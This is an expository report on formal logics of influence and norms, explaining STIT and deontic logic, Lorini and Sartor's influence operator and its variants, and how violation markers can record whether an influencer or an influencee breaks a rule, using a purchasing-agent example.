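# Logics of Influence and Norms: When One Agent May Lead Another to Act

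## Choices, obligations and the two questions about influence

Logics of influence and norms are formal languages for describing how one agent leads another to act, and whether either breaks a rule in the process. They combine deontic logic and STIT logic. Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright launched its modern symbolic form in 1951, drawing on the logic of necessity and possibility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006). STIT logic is named after the sentences it deals with, which have the form "agent i sees to it that p". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in the 1980s, and Horty's *Agency and deontic logic* (2001) joined it to deontic logic.

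More recently, Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, formally defined one agent influencing another. They did not combine this definition with a deontic logic, but they remarked in a single sentence near the end of the paper that doing so would separate permissible from impermissible influence, according to whether the influencer breaks a norm by exerting it or the influencee breaks one by conforming.

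### The purchasing case

Suppose a purchasing agent, j, buys parts for a company. Suppliers A and B have both sent quotes, and j must order from one of them. The company requires j to take the better quote, which is A's. Agent j itself also values ordering from A at 5 and ordering from B at 3, perhaps because A's paperwork is lighter. A second agent, i, wants the order to go to B.

Left alone, j orders from A. Its duty and its self-interest both favor this choice, but they are separate. If the payoffs were swapped, j would still have a duty to order from A, but it would also have a private reason to neglect that duty. Lorini and Sartor also separate duty from self-interest. In their logic, a choice is rational if it fits the agent's own preferences, and nothing about morality or law follows from that.

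There are several ways for i to move the order to B. It can pay j, threaten j, buy up A's stock so that A has nothing left to sell, or tell j something false about A's parts. For each of these, one can ask whether i may do it, and one can ask whether j may go along. That gives four possible pairs of answers:

- i may do it, and j may go along.
- i may do it, but j may not go along.
- i may not do it, but j may go along.
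- i may not do it, and j may not go along.

Everyday words often don't distinguish between these four pairs. Calling a deal "improper", for example, rules out the first pair but leaves the other three possible. Telling the pairs apart requires an exact account of what each agent did and a record of which norms bind which agent.

### Choices in branching time

STIT logic represents time as a tree in which each point has a single past and several possible futures. A moment is a point in the tree, together with all the ways things can go from it, and a history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's choice at a moment is a set of histories. By choosing, the agent rules out every history outside the set, but it usually cannot pick a single history, because other agents are acting too. The choices open to an agent at a moment never overlap, and together they cover every history through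 that moment.

Here is a small model of the purchasing case, made up for illustration. It has one moment, m, at which both agents act. While j places its order, i either advertises B or stays quiet.

```
             +-- h1: j orders from A, i advertises   --> m1   (j gets 5)
             |
             +-- h2: j orders from A, i stays quiet  --> m2   (j gets 5)
moment m ----+
             +-- h3: j orders from B, i advertises   --> m3   (j gets 3)
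             |
             +-- h4: j orders from B, i stays quiet  --> m4   (j gets 3)

choices of j at m:   {h1, h2}  and  {h3, h4}
choices of i at m:   {h1, h3}  and  {h2, h4}
```

Does j order from B? At m alone the question has no answer, since j does so on h3 and h4 and doesn't on h1 and h2. So a sentence is true or false at a moment and a history taken together, written m/h3 for moment m on history h3. (Lorini and Sartor evaluate sentences at "worlds" instead, but each of their worlds corresponds to exactly one such pair.)

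Two operators describe what is still open. The formula □p, historical necessity, is true at m/h when p is true on every history through m. The formula ◇p, possibility, is true when p is true on at least one of those histories; it is short for ¬□¬p, "it is not necessary that not p". What is necessary can change over time. B's winning the order is possible before the order goes out, but once it has gone out, no later choice can change whether B won it.

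Agency comes in two strengths. The weaker operator bears the name of Brian Chellas, who worked out an early version in the 1960s. Agent j sees to it that p in the Chellas sense, [j stit]p, when p is true on every history in the choice that j actually makes. The stronger operator is the deliberative stit, [j dstit]p. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, kept the Chellas condition and added a negative one, that p must fail on some other history through the same moment. As Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, writes it, the definition is short:

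[j dstit]p = [j stit]p ∧ ¬□p

Let a stand for "j orders from A" and b for "j orders from B". The table gives the values at m/h3, where i advertises and j orders from B.

| Formula | Value at m/h3 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ◇a | true | j orders from A on h1 |
| [j stit]b | true | b holds on h3 and h4, the whole of j's choice |
| [j dstit]b | true | the same, and b fails on h1 |
| □(a ∨ b) | true | j orders from one supplier or the other on all four histories |
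| [j stit](a ∨ b) | true | a ∨ b holds on h3 and h4 |
| [j dstit](a ∨ b) | false | a ∨ b fails nowhere |
| [i stit]b | false | i's choice contains h1, where j orders from A |

The rows for a ∨ b show why the second operator exists. In this model j has to order from somebody, so an order goes out whatever j chooses. Under the Chellas operator, j nevertheless sees to it that an order goes out. So does i, and every agent sees to it that every truth of logic holds. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, Chellas (1992) found this feature of his own early theory "difficult to believe". The deliberative operator lacks this feature, and Lorini and Sartor prefer it for describing the consequences of an action. The Chellas operator remains useful as a building block because it is simpler to reason with.

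The last row bears more directly on influence. On h3, i advertises B and B gets the order, as i wanted. Still, i did not see to it that B got the order, because i's advertising left j free to order from A and so did not guarantee the result.

An agent may also have only one option. Chellas reports that Belnap and Perloff call this a vacuous or Hobson's choice. The agent's one choice then contains every history through the moment. Whatever holds on all those histories is already inevitable, so the agent deliberately sees to nothing. If i buys up A's stock and j can then do nothing except order from B, j's order is no longer a deliberate act in this sense, though it would be if j could still refuse to order.

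The operator X, read "next", adds time to the language. Xp is true at m/h when p is true at the next moment along h. Suppose that an order with B puts the company under contract to B by the next moment, and that c stands for "the company is under contract to B". At m/h3, c is false and Xc is true. [j dstit]Xc is also true there, because c is true at the next moment on h3 and h4 but not on h1 or h2. Reversing the operators changes the meaning. X[j dstit]c means that at the next moment j deliberately sees to it that the contract exists, which is false because by then the contract exists on every remaining history. Under a further rule, no agent can choose now between two histories that still run together at the next moment.

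### Independence of agents

The model has one history for every combination of what i does and what j does. STIT logic requires every model to have at least one history for each combination of choices that the agents can make at a moment. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, call this principle the signature thesis of STIT theory. Lorini explains it as meaning that the choices of some agents can never deprive another agent of a choice.

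The assumption rules out interference only between choices made at the same moment. It seems to fail when two buyers both reach for the last unit in stock, since only one can get it. The usual repair is to describe the choices more modestly, so that each buyer can choose to reach for the unit but neither can choose to get it. An agent that acts earlier can still shrink the options that another agent has later, as i does when it buys up A's stock the day before j orders.

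It follows, as Lorini and Sartor mention in a footnote, that i can never see to it that j deliberately sees to something at that same moment. Suppose i did. Then j deliberately sees to it that p on every history in i's choice. Because j does so deliberately, p fails on some history through the moment, and that history belongs to one of j's available choices. By independence, this choice overlaps with i's choice. On any history in the overlap, j sees to it that p, so p must hold on every history in j's choice. But that choice contains the history on which p fails, which is a contradiction.

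So influence over a deliberate act cannot happen within a single moment. The influencer has to act first, and the influencee afterwards.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Nothing so far involves a norm. Deontic logic adds an operator O, read "it is obligatory that", and the traditional approach defines the other notions from it:

- p is permissible when ¬O¬p, that is, when it is not obligatory that p be false.
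- p is forbidden when O¬p, that is, when it is obligatory that p be false.
- p is optional when neither p nor its negation is obligatory.

Obligation and permission are related in the same way as necessity (□) and possibility (◇). But p can be obligatory and still false, because agents break rules, whereas a necessary p must be true. Standard systems also assume that obligations never conflict, so that Op excludes O¬p. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject this assumption.

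Logicians have also grown unhappy with the traditional definition of permission as the absence of a prohibition. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call this definition naive and list richer notions, including explicit permission and permission as an exception to an existing obligation. The purchasing case above contains a norm for j but none for i. Under the traditional definition, i may therefore do anything to j until someone states a norm against it. Under an explicit notion of permission, the lack of a norm for i leaves undecided what i may do to j.

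Norms bind particular agents, so Rong and Ding index O by agent, writing O_j for what j ought to do. At each moment, their models mark at least one of each agent's choices as allowed, and O_j p is true when p holds on every history in j's allowed choices. In the purchasing model, the company's rule marks {h1, h2} as allowed for j, but not {h3, h4}. O_j a is therefore true, meaning that j ought to order from A, and the permission to order from B, ¬O_j¬[j stit]b, is false. Whether i may advertise depends on a separate marking of i's own choices. The two markings can vary independently, so all four pairs of answers are possible.

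In these models, an action can change what an agent ought to do at later moments, but not at the moment the action is taken. In Rong and Ding's example, one person offers to sell another a phone at a set price. By accepting, the buyer takes on a duty to pay and gives the seller a duty to hand over the phone. Likewise, an influencer that moves first can change the duties the influencee has when it acts later.

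Duties are also owed to someone. Agent j owes its duty to the company, its principal, and wrongs the company by ordering from B. Rong and Ding consider adding a second index for the party to whom a duty is owed, in the spirit of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, but leave it out because they would first need axioms for combining duties to different parties into one overall duty.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

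Horty argued against defining what an agent ought to do as what it ought to be that the agent does, as many deontic logicians had. On that definition, "j ought to order from A" means the same as "it ought to be that j orders from A". The *Deontic Logic* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his counterexample, in which an agent holding $5 can keep it or gamble it and end up with either $10 or nothing. The best history is the one where the agent gambles and wins. If what ought to be is whatever holds on the best histories, then it ought to be that the agent gambles. But with no information about the odds, we would not say that the agent ought to gamble.

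Horty's own account uses the idea of dominance from decision theory to compare choices instead of histories. Roughly, one choice dominates another if it does at least as well however everything else turns out, and better in some case. Neither gambling nor refraining dominates the other, so the agent has no obligation either way. Critics have replied that the problem may have a different source. The same encyclopedia entry mentions an argument that very similar puzzles arise even when nobody acts. That would count against equating "ought" with "true in the best cases", but not against the link between the two oughts.

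The distinction affects what i can say in its own defence. Suppose B's parts have some chance of turning out far better than the quote suggests, so that the best history for the company is one on which j orders from B. Then i could truthfully say that, on the best-histories reading, the order ought to go to B, but it would not follow that j ought to send it there. Dominance doesn't establish j's duty either, since B might also turn out worse than A, so neither order dominates. The duty comes from the company's rule, and it is more natural to represent such a duty by marking choices as allowed, as Rong and Ding do, than by computing obligations from the value of outcomes.

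An obligation on an agent also has to fit what the agent can do, though philosophers disagree about how closely. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalize ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Traditional deontic STIT includes the version O_j p → ◇[j stit]p: if j ought to bring about p, then some available choice of j's guarantees p. On the day after i buys up A's stock, no choice of j's guarantees an order from A, so under this version j's duty to order from A has lapsed, though j did nothing to end it. A weaker version, which van Berkel and Lyon trace to Jaakko Hintikka, requires only that what is obligatory *ought* to be possible. With that version alone, the duty could remain even though j can no longer fulfil it. The answer to "may j go along?" can therefore depend on which logical principle is adopted. Some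 of the stronger versions also require that j be able to fall short of p. Like the negative condition in the deliberative stit, this requirement excludes the inevitable, so j cannot have a "duty" to let it happen.

The position of "not" also matters in norms on i. "i ought not to see to it that the order goes to B" forbids i to bring about that outcome. "i ought to see to it that the order does not go to B" gives i a duty to prevent it, including by stopping j and anyone else who might favour B. An outside agent will usually be under the first kind of norm at most. Both formulas mention only the outcome, but what i may or may not do concerns how it gets j to choose, and stating that requires an operator for influence on j's rational choice. Recording afterwards who broke a rule requires either an ordering of histories from better to worse, as in Horty's work, or what Broersen and colleagues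 call a violation constant, a proposition that is true where someone has broken a norm.

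## Influence as shaping another agent's rational choice

Moving first does not by itself make influence possible. Suppose i acts today and j places its order tomorrow. A natural way to write "i gets j to order from B" is

[i stit]X[j dstit]b

which means that i's choice guarantees that, at the next moment, j deliberately sees to it that the order goes to B. Lorini and Sartor prove that no formula of this shape can be true. If i's choice really guaranteed the order, then by tomorrow the order would be inevitable, and no agent deliberately sees to what is inevitable.

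### Why no agent can guarantee another's deliberate act

The proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that [i stit]X[j dstit]p is true for some p. Agt is the set of all agents, and [Agt stit] describes what they guarantee by acting together.

1. Spell out the deliberative stit. Agent i guarantees that, next, j's choice ensures p while p could still fail: [i stit]X([j stit]p ∧ ◇¬p).
2. Whatever one agent guarantees alone, all the agents guarantee together: [Agt stit]X([j stit]p ∧ ◇¬p).
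3. Even all the agents together cannot choose now between histories that still run together at the next moment. So what they guarantee about the next moment holds on every history through it: X□([j stit]p ∧ ◇¬p).
4. Whatever j sees to is true: X□(p ∧ ◇¬p).
5. A conjunction is necessary only if both its parts are: X(□p ∧ □◇¬p).
6. Whatever is necessary is true: X(□p ∧ ◇¬p).
7. At the next moment, then, p is true on every history and false on at least one, which is impossible.

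The argument depends mainly on the third step. Unlike the earlier result about acts at the same moment, this step does not assume that agents are independent, so giving up independence avoids that result but not this one. Weakening j's operator doesn't help much either. The formula [i stit]X[j stit]p is consistent, but steps 2 to 4 still hold and give X□p, so agent i can make j "see to" p in the Chellas sense only by making p inevitable.

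The puzzle predates the logic of influence. Belnap and Perloff (1993) proved a similar result in *In the realm of agents* for an operator on which an agent's earlier choice guarantees what is true now. They agreed with Chellas that, in everyday language, it would be bizarre to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. So they looked for other meanings of such sentences, using examples from *The Three Musketeers*. When Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she sees to it that he is obligated to retrieve them. When Cardinal Richelieu gets M. Bonacieux to agree to spy on his wife, the Cardinal sees to it that Bonacieux must either agree or return to his cell. When Kitty gets d'Artagnan to seduce her, she sees to it that he very probably will.

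None of these readings explains why the influencee acts as it does. D'Artagnan might disobey, and giving Bonacieux a choice between spying and prison doesn't determine which he will choose. But if Bonacieux dislikes prison more than spying, we know he will spy, and the spying is still his own action.

### Adding rational choices to the logic

Lorini and Sartor add preferences. They start from G. E. Moore's view of free will, on which an agent acts freely if it would have done otherwise had it chosen to. An agent can be free in this sense even if its preferences and circumstances determined its choice. An influencer can then change the circumstances so that the agent's own preferences lead it to the intended choice.

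In the formal models, some of each agent's choices at each moment carry a mark as rational. Write rat_j for "the choice that j is making is rational". (Lorini and Sartor write it ⟨j rstit⟩⊤.) Two definitions follow:

[j rdstit]p = rat_j → [j dstit]p

[i infl j]p = [i stit]X[j rdstit]p, where i and j are different agents

The first formula is true when, if j chooses rationally, j deliberately sees to p. The second, the influence operator, is true when i's choice guarantees that the first will be true at the next moment.

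With the new operator, the impossibility proof fails at step 4, which gives only X□(rat_j → (p ∧ ◇¬p)). So p holds on every history where j chooses rationally, but it may fail on the others. Those other histories keep p from being inevitable and make j's act deliberate.

The full logic is called DR-STIT, for "deterministic time and rational choices". Time is deterministic only in the sense that each history has exactly one next moment; the tree of moments still branches. Most of the axioms state things already covered, such as the independence of agents. Three concern rationality:

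- rat_j → [j stit]rat_j. Whether j is choosing rationally depends on j's own choice and not on what others do at the same moment.
- ◇rat_j. At every moment, j has at least one rational choice.
- rat_j → ([j rstit]p ↔ [j stit]p). Here [j rstit]p means "if j's choice is rational, j sees to it that p", so for a rational choice this operator and the Chellas operator agree.

Lorini and Sartor also sketch a proof that their axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true throughout all these models follows from them.

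In their own example, three fruits are on a table. Agent 1 eats one, and then agent 2 eats one of the remaining two. Agent 2 prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears.

| Agent 1 eats | Left for agent 2 | Agent 2's rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| the apple | banana, pear | banana |
| the banana | apple, pear | apple |
| the pear | apple, banana | apple |

By eating the apple, agent 1 influences agent 2 to eat the banana, without speaking to it or offering it anything. Agent 2 could still eat the pear instead, but that would go against its own preferences.

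### Three routes to the same choice

Lorini and Sartor list three ways to bring about such a change: adding options, removing options, and changing what the options are worth to the influencee. Each can change where j places the order in the purchasing case. As before, ordering from A is worth 5 to j and ordering from B is worth 3. Suppose j can also send no order, which is worth 0. The other numbers below are invented for illustration.

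| What i does first | Route | Ordering from A | Ordering from B | j's rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays quiet | none | 5 | 3 | A |
| arranges a second deal with B, with light paperwork | adds an option | 5 | 3, or 6 under the new deal | B, under the new deal |
| buys up A's stock | removes an option | not available | 3 | B |
| promises j 4 for ordering from B | changes payoffs | 5 | 7 | B |
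| threatens j with a loss of 3 for ordering from A | changes payoffs | 2 | 3 | B |

The last two rows assume that i will carry out its promise or threat. Modelling an influencer that changes only what j believes about its options also requires a way to represent belief.

The formula [i infl j]b is true in every row except the first. It does not record whether j ended up richer or poorer, or whether i used a promise, a threat or a purchase. The operator is therefore general, but a norm stated with it alone could not allow rewards while forbidding threats. The boundaries between the routes also depend partly on how one describes them. One could treat the promise of 4 as adding an option, "order from B and collect the bonus", and the formula would be true under either description.

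The third row depends on j being able to refrain from sending an order. Otherwise j would face a Hobson's choice, with only one option available, so its order would not be deliberate and i would not be influencing j. So the more completely i controls j's situation, the less i counts as influencing j. This result is counterintuitive but right for a logic that has to record whose act the order was.

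### What follows from the definition

Lorini and Sartor list six principles that hold in every model. Three of them limit what influence can be towards:

- [i infl j]p → [i stit]X◇¬p. If i influences j towards p, then i guarantees that p could still fail at the next moment.
- ¬[i infl j]⊤. No agent influences another towards a logical truth.
- ¬[i infl j]⊥. No agent influences another towards a contradiction.

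These limits depend on the axiom that j always has a rational choice. If j could reach a moment where none of its choices was rational, then "if j chooses rationally, j deliberately sees to p" would be true there for every p, because j could not choose rationally. An agent that brought j to such a moment would influence j towards every p, including contradictions.

The fourth principle is ¬([i infl j]p ∧ [i infl k]¬p), meaning that agent i cannot influence one agent towards p and another towards its opposite. If it did, both j and k would have a rational choice at the next moment. By independence, those two choices share a history, and on that history p would be both true and false. Similar reasoning applies when two rivals try to influence one agent. Suppose that supplier A can promise j 3 for its loyalty at the same moment that i promises j 4 for ordering from B. If both do so, A's order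 is worth 8 to j and B's is worth 7, so j orders from A. Agent i's promise therefore does not guarantee that j will rationally choose B, and [i infl j]b is false, even on a history where A promises nothing and j orders from B. The operator requires i's choice to suffice whatever other agents might do at the same time, so few real offers in a competitive market would satisfy it.

If i influences j towards p and also towards q, then i influences j towards "p and q", but the converse fails. Let q be "the office is open tomorrow", and suppose that q is already certain. By promising j 4, i influences j towards "the order goes to B and the office is open", since j's rational choice makes this true and ordering from A would make it false. But i does not influence j towards q, because j cannot affect whether the office opens. An influencer may therefore lead another agent to bring about a conjunction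 without leading it to bring about each conjunct, so a charge against i has to specify the conjunct in question.

The last principle concerns chains of influence. Let k be a broker whom i pays to buy up A's stock, after which j orders from B. This takes three moments, one for each agent's choice, and the principle allows two equivalent descriptions of it:

[i infl k][k infl j]b ↔ [i infl k]X[j rdstit]b

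On the left, i influences k to influence j. On the right, i influences k to see to it that j, if rational, will deliberately order from B. Neither formula implies that i has guaranteed anything about j. If k keeps the money and does nothing, j orders from A as before. Each link holds only if the agent in it chooses rationally, and each further link adds another such condition.

### Strong influence

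The operator is easy to satisfy in one kind of case. Suppose that j is going to order from A tomorrow whatever anyone does today, although it could do otherwise. Then [i infl j]a is true for every agent i other than j, including one that spends the whole day asleep. Lorini and Sartor therefore define strong influence, which adds a condition:

[i sinfl j]p = [i infl j]p ∧ ¬□X[j rstit]p

The added condition requires that, on some history through the present moment, j's next choice is rational and does not ensure p. Agent i's actual choice excludes every such history, so the history must belong to another choice available to i. The sleeper fails this condition, but the agent that promises 4 meets it because j would have ordered from A if i had stayed quiet.

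By the same reasoning, though, i strongly influences j to order from A by staying quiet, since j would have ordered from B if i had paid. An agent with enough money to buy j's order strongly influences j to do its duty just by keeping the money. In the fruit example, agent 1 likewise strongly influences agent 2 to eat the apple, which agent 2 wanted all along, by eating the pear, because agent 1 could have eaten the apple instead.

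The formula compares i's choice with anything else i could have done. This does not quite match Lorini and Sartor's prose description, in which genuine influence makes the influencee prefer something other than what it would have preferred without the change. To match that description, we would have to choose one of i's choices as the default, and people who argue about threats and offers often disagree about which choice that should be.

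Another way to strengthen the operator is to replace i's Chellas stit with a deliberative one. The result is [i dstit]X[j rdstit]p, which is equivalent to [i infl j]p ∧ ¬□X[j rdstit]p. This differs from strong influence when i's alternative would have made p inevitable. Suppose that i can only promise j 4 or forge an order to B in the company's name. The order goes to B in both cases, so the promise is not strong influence. But only the promise makes the order j's own deliberate act, so by promising, i deliberately sees to it that j, if rational, will order from B. Strong influence always implies this deliberate influence, but this example shows that the converse fails.

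If strong influence replaces influence throughout, five of the six principles still hold, but the one about chains fails, contrary to Lorini and Sartor's remark that all six hold. It fails when the broker k has the forger's two options, buying up A's stock or forging the order, and will forge unless i pays it to buy the stock. By paying, i strongly influences k to see to it that j, if rational, deliberately orders from B. But k does not strongly influence j, because the order would have gone to B either way. So the right-hand side is true and the left-hand side is false.

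### Influence towards inaction

An influencer may also want another agent to hold back. Belnap and Perloff define refraining as a kind of action: to refrain from seeing to p is to see to it that one does not see to it that p. With the deliberative operator this becomes [j dstit]¬[j dstit]p, which is true exactly when j could have deliberately seen to p and did not. Influence towards inaction then needs no new operator. It is enough to put ¬[j dstit]p in the place of p:

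[i infl j]¬[j dstit]p = [i stit]X(rat_j → [j dstit]¬[j dstit]p)

Preventing an act is different from influencing someone not to do it. In one of Belnap and Perloff's cases, the Count de Wardes kidnaps Mme Bonacieux so that she does not keep her rendezvous. He guarantees that she does not act, regardless of her preferences. In STIT logic, one agent can guarantee that another does not do something, but can never guarantee that another deliberately does something.

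In the purchasing case, when i promises j 4, it influences j to order from B and to refrain from ordering from A, since j could still have ordered from A. When i buys up A's stock, it influences j to order from B but only prevents j from ordering from A. If the company later asks why j did not order from A, j has an excuse in the second scenario that it lacks in the first.

### Testing the definition

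Lorini and Sartor allow for unintentional influence, as when someone uses up a resource, and their operator does not refer to what i knows or intends. If i buys A's stock because its own factory needs the parts, it influences j just as much as if it had planned to divert the order. This is reasonable for a notion of what i's choice leads to, but it means that the operator cannot by itself settle whether i is to blame. A rule against influencing j towards b would prohibit the purchase in both cases unless it also mentioned i's knowledge or purpose.

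Ties are a harder case. If i promises exactly 2 for ordering from B, both orders are worth 5 to j and both are rational. Then i influences j neither towards A nor towards B, because j could rationally choose the other. It still influences j towards ordering from one of them, since sending no order is worth 0. Suppose j takes the 2 and orders from B, which it would not have done without the promise. Most people would say that i influenced j, but under this definition it did not. The promise made ordering from B acceptable to j, and the definition has no operator for that. Such an operator could require that at least one of j's rational choices lead to b, but it would be much easier to satisfy, and i could then influence j in opposite directions at once.

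The influencee can also make a mistake. After the promise of 4, j might misread a form and order from A. The formula [i infl j]b was still true when i acted, since it concerns only what j does if it chooses rationally. The everyday claim "i got j to order from B" also implies that j then chose rationally, so we can write it as [i infl j]b ∧ X rat_j. Only this longer formula implies that j ordered from B. The distinction matters for norms because j can break its duty to the company only by ordering from B, whereas i may already have broken a rule by making the promise.

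The influence operator has no degrees, so it cannot express that j responds to such promises only eight times in ten. If B is j's only rational choice in the model, [i infl j]b is true and the other two cases count as mistakes. If both choices are rational, the formula is false. Belnap and Perloff would handle Kitty's case by saying that she sees to it that d'Artagnan's act is highly probable. They advise keeping probability separate in the language and combining it with stit when needed, because a stit operator with built-in probability would make problems harder to analyze. They also doubt that it makes sense to give objective probabilities to the outcomes of whole moments, and would rather attach them to small, local events. Applied to influence, their suggestion would replace "i guarantees that j does b if rational" with "i guarantees that j will probably do b". This would suit an influencee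 whose behavior we know only from statistics, but it would drop the link to j's preferences.

In DR-STIT the mark of rationality is a primitive, so nothing in the logic derives it from the 5 and the 3. Lorini and Sartor list this as a limitation to remove in later work. In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that*, Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin criticize the version of the logic that Lorini and Sartor published in 2016 on the same point. They object that if "j is rational" is just another atomic proposition, it has no connection with the choices that j makes. They replace it with a formula that describes when j gets an outcome it likes best.

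Herzig and colleagues give an example of two agents in a room where the heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 controls the heating and agent 2 controls the window. Agent 2 wants to save energy, so it wants the window closed whenever the heating is on, and otherwise it doesn't care. "Agent 2 is rational" therefore becomes "next, if the heating is on, the window is closed". Agent 1 switches on the heating. They then consider everything agent 2 might do at that same moment, including closing the window, in which case it only has to leave it shut afterwards. In every case, if agent 2 is rational at the next moment, it deliberately sees to it that the window is closed after that. So agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to ensure the window is closed, without changing what agent 2 wants.

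Under this repair, an agent's rationality may depend on what other agents do, because they can also affect whether the best outcome comes about. If a third agent closes the window, agent 2 might count as rational even though it did nothing. DR-STIT rules this out with its axiom that an agent's rationality depends only on its own choice. Herzig and colleagues also offer a version that lists the conditions under which it is rational for an agent to attempt each action and stays closer to that axiom.

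### Logics in which one agent can make another act

The original puzzle does not arise in the logics of "bringing it about", a separate family that goes back to Stig Kanger and Ingmar Pörn. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) compares them with STIT. The basic formula, E_i p, means "i brings it about that p", and E_i E_j p means "i brings it about that j brings it about that p". This second formula is consistent, so it can express "i made j order from B" directly.

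It is consistent because the models impose less structure. In Dag Elgesem's version, a function assigns to each agent, at each world and for each goal, the worlds in which the agent realizes its ability to reach that goal. The agent brings the goal about if the actual world is one of them. What an agent brings about must be true, and no agent brings about a logical truth. But the models don't connect one agent's function with another's, and the language has no operator for what is inevitable at a moment. So the argument that i's success would leave j without an alternative can't be made in these models.

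Lorini and Sartor hold that an outcome belongs to an agent's action only if it might not have come about without that action. If i's choice already guaranteed the order, j's action does not meet this condition, and a logic that still credits j with the order does not capture what makes it j's act. They also object that neither Pörn's logic nor the later one by Felipe Santos, Andrew Jones and José Carmo can represent time, although the influencer's choice works by limiting what the influencee can do afterwards.

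Ordinary speech, by contrast, is full of sentences about making people do things. *Action theories* concedes that the STIT result may seem unfortunate to common sense, though it fits well with game theory. The chapter also questions the independence of agents, with an example of two people at a narrow door that is much like the one of two buyers reaching for the last unit. The "bringing it about" logics don't assume independence, so they don't have to be changed to handle such cases.

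These logics also address whether i has done something when i makes j do it, a question the influence operator does not cover. A common-law maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts himself, and some logicians accept the corresponding principle, E_i E_j p → E_i p. Elgesem rejects it. Nicolas Troquard proposes a compromise on which i and j bring about p together. Santos, Jones and Carmo use two operators. G, for indirect agency, satisfies the maxim, while E, for direct agency, satisfies the opposite rule, E_i E_j p → ¬E_i p. On their account, if i pays j to order from B, i brings about the order indirectly but not directly.

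That is useful for describing a company, where managers answer for what they have others do. It cannot be expressed as directly in DR-STIT, because paying j does not guarantee the order and i therefore does not see to it. But E_i E_j b is equally true whether i used a promise, a threat or hypnosis, and it does not represent what else j could have done or why j didn't do it. The influence operator is better suited to deciding whether j broke a norm by going along, since j's alternatives matter a great deal to that question.

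The disagreement also depends partly on how finely the model divides time. In one example, j is an ordering program that sends the order to B whenever i pays and to A whenever i doesn't. If the model treats the payment and the order as one step and drops independence, it has only two histories: "i pays and the order goes to B" and "i doesn't pay and the order goes to A". On the first, i deliberately sees to it that j deliberately sees to the order, so E_i E_j b holds. If the order instead comes one moment after the payment, only one history remains once i has paid, so the order is inevitable and j no longer deliberately does anything. To make the order j's act again, the modeler has to add a history on which j turns the payment down, and mark that choice as irrational. Such a history is plausible for a human buyer, but if j is a program that has never turned a payment down, the modeler has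 to decide whether to include it.

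## Adding norms: who breaks a rule, the influencer or the influencee

When i promises j 4 for ordering from B, [i infl j]b is true whether i is a salesman buying a favor or an auditor testing j's honesty. Distinguishing these cases requires norms as well as preferences. Lorini and Sartor proposed adding a deontic logic for this purpose, but DR-STIT has no operator for obligation or permission, and they wrote no formula for a violation by either agent.

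The system below is constructed for this report and is not a published one. It takes its influence operator from Lorini and Sartor and its method of recording violations from older work in deontic logic. The results follow from these parts, but one could combine them differently.

### Fixed rules and ranked outcomes

The simplest way to add norms is to mark the choices that break them. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, recounts how Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger reduced obligation to necessity. They added a constant meaning "all normative demands are met", and then read "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if all demands are met, p is true". A violation marker is the negation of that constant, with an index for the agent. Let v_i be true at m/h exactly when the choice that i makes there breaks a norm. Obligation and permission then become:

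O_i p = □(¬v_i → p)

P_i p = ◇(¬v_i ∧ p)

Two axioms govern the markers:

- v_i → [i stit]v_i. Whether i breaks a norm depends on i's own choice.
- ◇¬v_i. At every moment, i has at least one choice that breaks no norm.

Rong and Ding place matching conditions on their allowed choices. They defend the first by arguing that what an agent ought to do concerns its own actions, not things outside its control. The drawback is that j cannot break a norm through bad luck. If another agent's simultaneous act determines whether j's parts arrive on time, "j must deliver on time" has to be restated as a norm about what j can choose, such as sending the parts by Monday.

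A marker can also record to whom an agent owes a duty. Lorini uses markers v_{i,j}, which are true where agent i has not fulfilled a commitment to agent j. In his example, a member of a conference's programme committee agrees to review some papers for the chair. From then on, the marker is true on every history where the member never reviews them. Reviewing the papers fulfils the commitment. In the purchasing case, v_{j,c} would mean that j has wronged the company, c.

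Horty's approach starts from values instead. Shi breaks it into three steps: rank the histories, use dominance to find the best choices, and say that an agent ought to see to whatever all of its best choices guarantee. Lorini and Sartor point out that the ranking gives each history one value for the whole community.

Both approaches end with a set of allowed choices, and at a single moment they yield the same logic. A key step of the proof, given in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019), is that if a choice fails to guarantee something obligatory, an ideal choice dominates it. Each agent has an ideal choice, and the step relies on the independence of agents to guarantee a history on which all of them choose ideally. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses the equivalence to drop values from its models.

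The two approaches differ when an influencer changes the values. Suppose the order is worth 10 to the company if it goes to A and 8 if it goes to B, and nothing else counts. Under either approach, j ought to order from A. Now i, which also sells the company steel, commits to a price rise that will cost the company 5 if A gets the order. Ordering from A is now worth 5, and ordering from B is still worth 8. On Horty's account, j now ought to order from B. If the company has a fixed rule that j must take the better quote for the parts, j still ought to order from A until the company changes the rule.

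The right answer depends on the influencee. A clerk with a purchasing rule has to follow it and report the pressure, but a director whose duty is to do the best for the company may well have to give in. So choosing between markers and a ranking partly means choosing what sort of duty the influencee has, and that choice can determine whether i's pressure leads j to break a norm or changes what the norm requires.

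Information can have a similar effect if the ranking takes uncertainty into account. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) defines the obligatory action as the one with the highest expected value, and applies this to the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and the sandbags can protect only one shaft. Protecting the right shaft saves all ten, protecting the wrong one saves none, and protecting neither saves nine. Dominance permits all three actions, because for any two of them, each beats the other in one of the two cases. Protecting neither has the highest expected value, since it saves nine miners and protecting one shaft saves five on average. If i then tells j where the miners are, j ought to protect that shaft, although no outcome has changed in value.

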